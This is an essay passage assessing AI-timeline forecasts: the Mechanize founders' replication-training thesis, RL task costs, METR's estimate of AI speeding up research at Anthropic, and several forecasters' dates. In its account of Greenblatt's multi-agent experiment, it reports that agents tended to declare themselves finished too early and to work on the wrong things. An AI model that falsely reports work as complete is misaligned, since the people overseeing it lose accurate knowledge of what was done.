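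Labs have since tested the idea in practice, though not cleanly. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that major gains in capability were coming from more RL. One founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Labs were buying separate tasks for spreadsheets, expense reports and sales software, which they would have less reason to do if skill in one kind of office work readily carried over to the rest. The purchases fit the Mechanize founders' advice to train on many kinds of work. A cleaner test would hold computing power fixed while adding kinds of environment, and measure the model on a kind left out of training.

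Greenblatt accepted that better environments would matter but did not expect them to cause a jump in progress. He thought a good part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 had already come from better environments, so further improvements would be needed just to stay on trend. AI advances along a fairly straight line because labs keep finding things that each feel like a breakthrough to the people working on them. He counted perhaps two developments in 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale, and the scaled-up pretraining that began with GPT-1.

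The founders' analogy suggests a third. Their supporters could reply that labs had increased computing power for RL but had only poor tasks to use it on. Greenblatt considered that possible but poorly supported by public evidence. His position seems the safer default, and it does little to weaken the founders' long forecast, which assumes steady progress.

Other researchers have extended replication beyond software. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had models reproduce scientific papers. Papers usually leave out details, so the model has to form and test guesses about what the original researchers did. This is closer to the open-ended work that the founders thought copying software would not teach. The grades are less certain, however, because they come from automatically generated rubrics rather than a direct comparison with a working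 program.

### From copying software to simulating colleagues

Within two months of the replication essay, the founders were stressing the quality of training tasks over their quantity. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that a model would soon make 64 attempts at each task and produce 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480, or $2,400 if the task is used five times. They argued that a lab spending this much to run a task should not skimp on making it, and predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The figure of 64 attempts came from their earlier account of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek actually used 16, which would lower the total to $600.

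Greenblatt thought they had overstated average spending by a factor of ten or more. About halfway through the forecast period, Barber and Denain's interviewees said the usual range was $200 to $2,000 and that $20,000 was possible but rare. That is below the prediction, though not by as much as Greenblatt expected. The emphasis on quality has held up better. In July 2026, Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* also favored "fidelity over sheer count" in environments for agents that use computers.

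The advice does not fit well with the June essay, which presented replication as a way to produce tasks in bulk. Mechanize has since given job applicants examples of its work that go well beyond copying a program. A model might have to question a simulated stakeholder to track down a subtle display bug, look for problems in a newly added feature with no further instructions, or solve a design problem while following a codebase's conventions. The company likes tasks that models fail for realistic reasons, such as making an important design decision without consulting the people it affects.

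Its graders combine ordinary tests with a rubric that a language model applies. Tests are reliable but require the task's author to specify exactly what the model should do, while a language model is more flexible but less consistent. This mixture departs from replication training, which relies entirely on tests.

Each task takes one engineer about a week to make. If all of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff made tasks, and each task represented a month of human work, a year's output would represent less than 150 working years. The June estimate called for at least 26,000 working years. Mechanize's business therefore no longer depends on the replication thesis, and the thesis could be right even if other suppliers do most of the copying.

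Coding agents now copy software outside training. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows such tools, described an official emulator of Amazon's cloud services written by a swarm of agents, which made 29,684 commits (recorded changes to the code) in its first three weeks. In November 2026 Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, on attempts to rewrite it in the language Rust. Stenberg counted a little over 200 recent bug fixes that the rewrites lacked, and expected another 200 within a month. A copy that matches a program when tested can still fall behind as the original changes, so one-off replication tasks also leave out the skill of maintaining software.

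### The charge of hastening dangerous AI

Critics objected to Mechanize's general aim of automating work, but they called its choice to start with software especially irresponsible. AIs that program well could help build their successors, which would leave less time to make powerful systems safe.

Barnett replied that a software-only singularity is unlikely, and that software engineering matters mainly because it makes up a large and growing share of white-collar pay. He would not think the work harmful even if he expected such a singularity. He thinks faster AI would bring medical, technological and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harm great enough to outweigh them. At the company's launch, Barnett and colleagues had written that they wanted to realize the benefits of automation "as soon as possible".

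The first part of this reply is now weaker, at least for anyone who shares Erdil's current view that an intelligence explosion before 2029 has around a 20% chance. One critic asked whether the danger was unlikely enough to risk everything on, and a one-in-five chance is too high for that. The argument then depends on the second part, where the word "predictably" sets too low a standard. A danger that might be severe and irreversible can be worth slowing down for even when nobody can predict that it will happen.

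Mechanize may have little influence, because the labs and many other companies also build environments. That would reduce both the harm its critics fear and the benefits Barnett claims by the same amount.

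## Shorter forecasts and the evidence since 2025

The best-known case for a much shorter timeline comes from Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then develops into superintelligence within a year. They now regularly forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading lab would keep using for coding even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland.

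| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision relied mainly on tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had come to think that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

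Progress also surprised Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. In January 2026 she expected the best 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

With a measure that noisy, the forecasters wanted other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the labs. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, its doubling time at five months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20:

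log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. His final date was earlier mainly because the group's full model lets progress accelerate as AI takes over more of the work.

The starting value is largely a guess. A METR study of developers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 4. Starting from 1.04 would move the simple estimate to spring 2030. If growth instead slowed as it does in Erdil's revenue curve, with each doubling taking 1/0.7 times as long as the last, an uplift of 20 would arrive in early 2030. Erdil's kind of caution therefore delays the Automated Coder by less than two years, so most of the gap between his forecast and Kokotajlo's must come from what happens afterwards.

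The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the leading lab's revenue, and Kokotajlo got about the same date. Erdil used revenue too but reached a far later date, because he asked what AI would earn after replacing every remote worker, while the project asked what a lab would earn once AI could take over its coding. Kokotajlo found the agreement between his methods striking, though the forecasters admitted that they might unconsciously have chosen inputs that suited their existing views.

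### The speed-up at Anthropic

In November 2026 the group's forecasts became much shorter. METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

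In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning AIs that a lab would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

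The founders' main objection to a runaway speed-up was that extra researchers, human or artificial, would run short of computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much AI must be helping if METR is right. Software is only one source of better models, so it must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. She assumed that labor and computing power matter equally and can partly replace each other, which makes the speed of software progress proportional to the square root of labor. Researchers would then have to be four to nine times as productive. She raised this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of 12.

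That is a large effect, but it doesn't rule out the founders' bottleneck. In the formula from section 2, their manufacturing estimate limits software progress to about six times its original speed. With 12 times as much research labor, software progress would be 2.6 times as fast, compared with 3.5 times on Cotra's assumption. Both are roughly what METR's estimate requires. The two assumptions would give clearly different results only later. If researchers became 100 times as productive, software progress would be ten times as fast on Cotra's assumption and about four times as fast on the founders'.

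The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecast moved this far because of one partly secret assessment, so it could easily move back.

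Three weeks later, Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the evidence still did not justify high credence in a software-only singularity. He put the chance of one in the next three years at 10 to 20%. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing a large amount of data to learn something, to disappear quickly after that.

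### How much of the gap is real?

Anthropic has made one of the shortest forecasts, predicting "powerful AI", roughly Amodei's country of geniuses in a data center, by early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. But in early 2026 he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

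Greenblatt and Cotra also forecast parity, the point at which an organization would lose less by dismissing everyone working in a field than by going back to the AI of 2020. People might still be useful then, so parity is easier to reach than full automation.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
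| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 |
| Cotra | Parity in producing AI, including physical industry | Mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive work | About mid-2034 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in physical industry, technology and warfare | Late 2034 |
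| Erdil | "Full automation" | 2040 |

Many of these dates are compatible. An Automated Coder in 2028 would not contradict Erdil's 2040 date, because the founders expected AI to write nearly all code long before it could fully replace software engineers. Greenblatt's forecast for physical industry is only about five years earlier than Erdil's for full automation, and part of that gap comes from Greenblatt's use of parity, which is a weaker standard.

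The forecasters do disagree about white-collar work, because an AI that can do all of it has essentially reached the founders' full automation of remote work, and the AI Futures Project thinks this is about as likely as not before 2028. Greenblatt's date is roughly halfway between the AI Futures Project's and Erdil's. But he made his forecasts in the spring, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. If he accepts METR's central estimate, his dates should now be earlier.

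Opinion around the founders has also shifted. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, which is five years after he released the episode whose title put AGI 30 years away.

### Very large software tasks

Greenblatt revised his forecast mostly because of software tasks that are enormous but easy to check. He wrote a program to coordinate many AI agents and gave it two projects he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then left the agents mostly alone.

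The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects. One result beat, or came close to beating, a large closed-source program in some respects but fell short in others, had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. Both had poor code. The agents also tended to declare themselves finished too early and to work on the wrong things, so Greenblatt occasionally had to remind them of their priorities.

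The agents succeeded because they could correct themselves. An agent can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat. One bad decision seldom ruins the project, since a later test is likely to expose it. Greenblatt estimated that on such tasks, when they need no new ideas, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tests, while he had expected it to be only about four times as long. He thought the horizon for 90% reliability was far shorter.

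The agents did much worse on a difficult AI research problem that required improving something experts had already optimized. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, chose poorly among ideas and wasted hours waiting for experiments to finish. When Greenblatt tried to automate AI safety research, the system could handle straightforward pieces that would take a person a day to a few weeks, and poor judgment was again the main obstacle.

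Redwood Research found AIs especially good at replicating software, which is what the founders had proposed to train them on. This result does little to help decide between the founders' thesis and a short timeline, because people who hold either view would expect it. The founders expected replication training to produce AIs that could build vast projects but lacked judgment about what to build. Someone who expects AI to automate research by 2028 also expects it to become good at large software projects along the way.

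Greenblatt's revision was accordingly modest. If his probability of full automation of AI research by 2028 rose from 15% to his more exact figure of 26%, the odds roughly doubled, so he treated the evidence as about twice as likely if that automation happens as if it doesn't. He thought that most AI research differs from these tasks, because experiments are expensive or someone must judge which ideas are worth testing. It seemed to him that agents' judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities and transferred poorly between fields, as the founders' long forecast requires.

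The results also don't show that replication training works. Labs may have trained the models on similar tasks, but an AI that can check its own work will do well on easily tested projects even without such training. Greenblatt thinks easy checking helps both when a lab trains the model and when the model does the job.

### The founders' 2025 claims, checked

Agents can now operate ordinary travel websites, so booking a flight is no longer a useful example of something AI cannot do. Erdil's point that booking flights is only a small part of a travel agent's job still holds.

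**Interesting mathematics.** AI has now produced interesting mathematics, which Besiroglu thought it had not done as of April 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*).

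He also distinguished between solving problems and inventing concepts. The proof is much weaker evidence about AI's ability to invent concepts, because a proof can settle a famous question without giving mathematicians a new idea that they use elsewhere. The proof is also consistent with the founders' wider theory, since Moravec's paradox predicts that AI will master abstract subjects such as mathematics before ordinary physical and office work.

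The founders look too cautious on revenue. In 2025 Erdil expected the leading labs to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year in 2028 or 2029. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years and was in the $10 billion range by early 2026. The AI Futures Project expected this growth to slow soon and used a rate of five to seven times a year. Even at five times a year, Anthropic alone would pass $30 billion in late 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

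OpenAI was on course for about $12 billion in revenue in 2025. If that doubled every year, it would reach almost $100 billion in 2028, a year ahead of the company's target, and pass $500 billion in 2031. But $500 billion is only a fortieth of the $20 trillion that Erdil associated with the full automation of remote work.

Anthropic's record also counts against the slowdown that Erdil assumed for Nvidia, in which the growth rate falls by 30% at each doubling. Anthropic grew tenfold a year for several years, which is more than three doublings a year. The size of the slowdown still matters more than anything else in the calculation. Revenue that starts at $10 billion and at first grows fivefold a year needs 11 doublings to reach $20 trillion. That takes under five years with no slowdown, about eight and a half years if the growth rate falls by 10% at each doubling, and about 50 years if it falls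 by 30%. Anthropic's growth does not settle which of these assumptions is right, because one young company is a poor guide to when the whole industry will slow.

**Nvidia's linear growth.** Erdil had noticed that Nvidia's annualized revenue was rising by a steady $80 billion a year. If that continued from $150 billion, revenue would grow 53% in the first year and 35% in the second, and would total about $2 trillion between April 2025 and the end of 2030. Erdil had already rejected this linear projection as too pessimistic.

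Investment forecasts suggest that he was right to. In Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, the host and the analyst Dylan Patel discussed a forecast of more than $10 trillion in total AI investment by the end of this decade. Nvidia could stay on the straight line only if it received at most about a fifth of that money.

**Flat revenue per chip.** Erdil had noted that AI's revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. Dylan Patel argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can now outbid other buyers because they earn more from the same computing power. But the average across all chips could still be flat, since Patel is only comparing these two companies with their rivals.

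As of late November 2026, AI had not clearly passed Besiroglu's Steam test, which requires finishing an unfamiliar video game. If Erdil's prediction for 2027 is right, the founders will soon have reason, by their own test, to adopt a shorter timeline.

Like the founders, most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. *AI 2027* was also a little too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual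 progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. But forecasters' accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence about the years after 2030, when most of Erdil's probability falls.

### Slower progress in ordinary work

Evidence from ordinary work gives the founders' caution some support. Greenblatt estimated that models' time horizons were two to three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work than on METR's tests. He did not think this gap was growing quickly, and if horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, the gap amounts to only four to six months of progress. The low uplift in METR's study of developers also supports the founders' caution, but METR thought that people who expected AI to help them had been less likely to take part, which may have lowered the result.

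One reader objected to Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030, saying that he used AI at work every day and saw no sign of it. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He thinks it naive to look at a capable model and conclude that it can already automate all white-collar work.

Slow progress in other jobs would not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI can speed up research at one lab long before other companies reorganize around it. Slow adoption is a problem for the founders' forecast of rapid growth through the ordinary use of AI. It matters less to Kokotajlo's forecast, in which the labs automate their own research before the rest of the economy changes.
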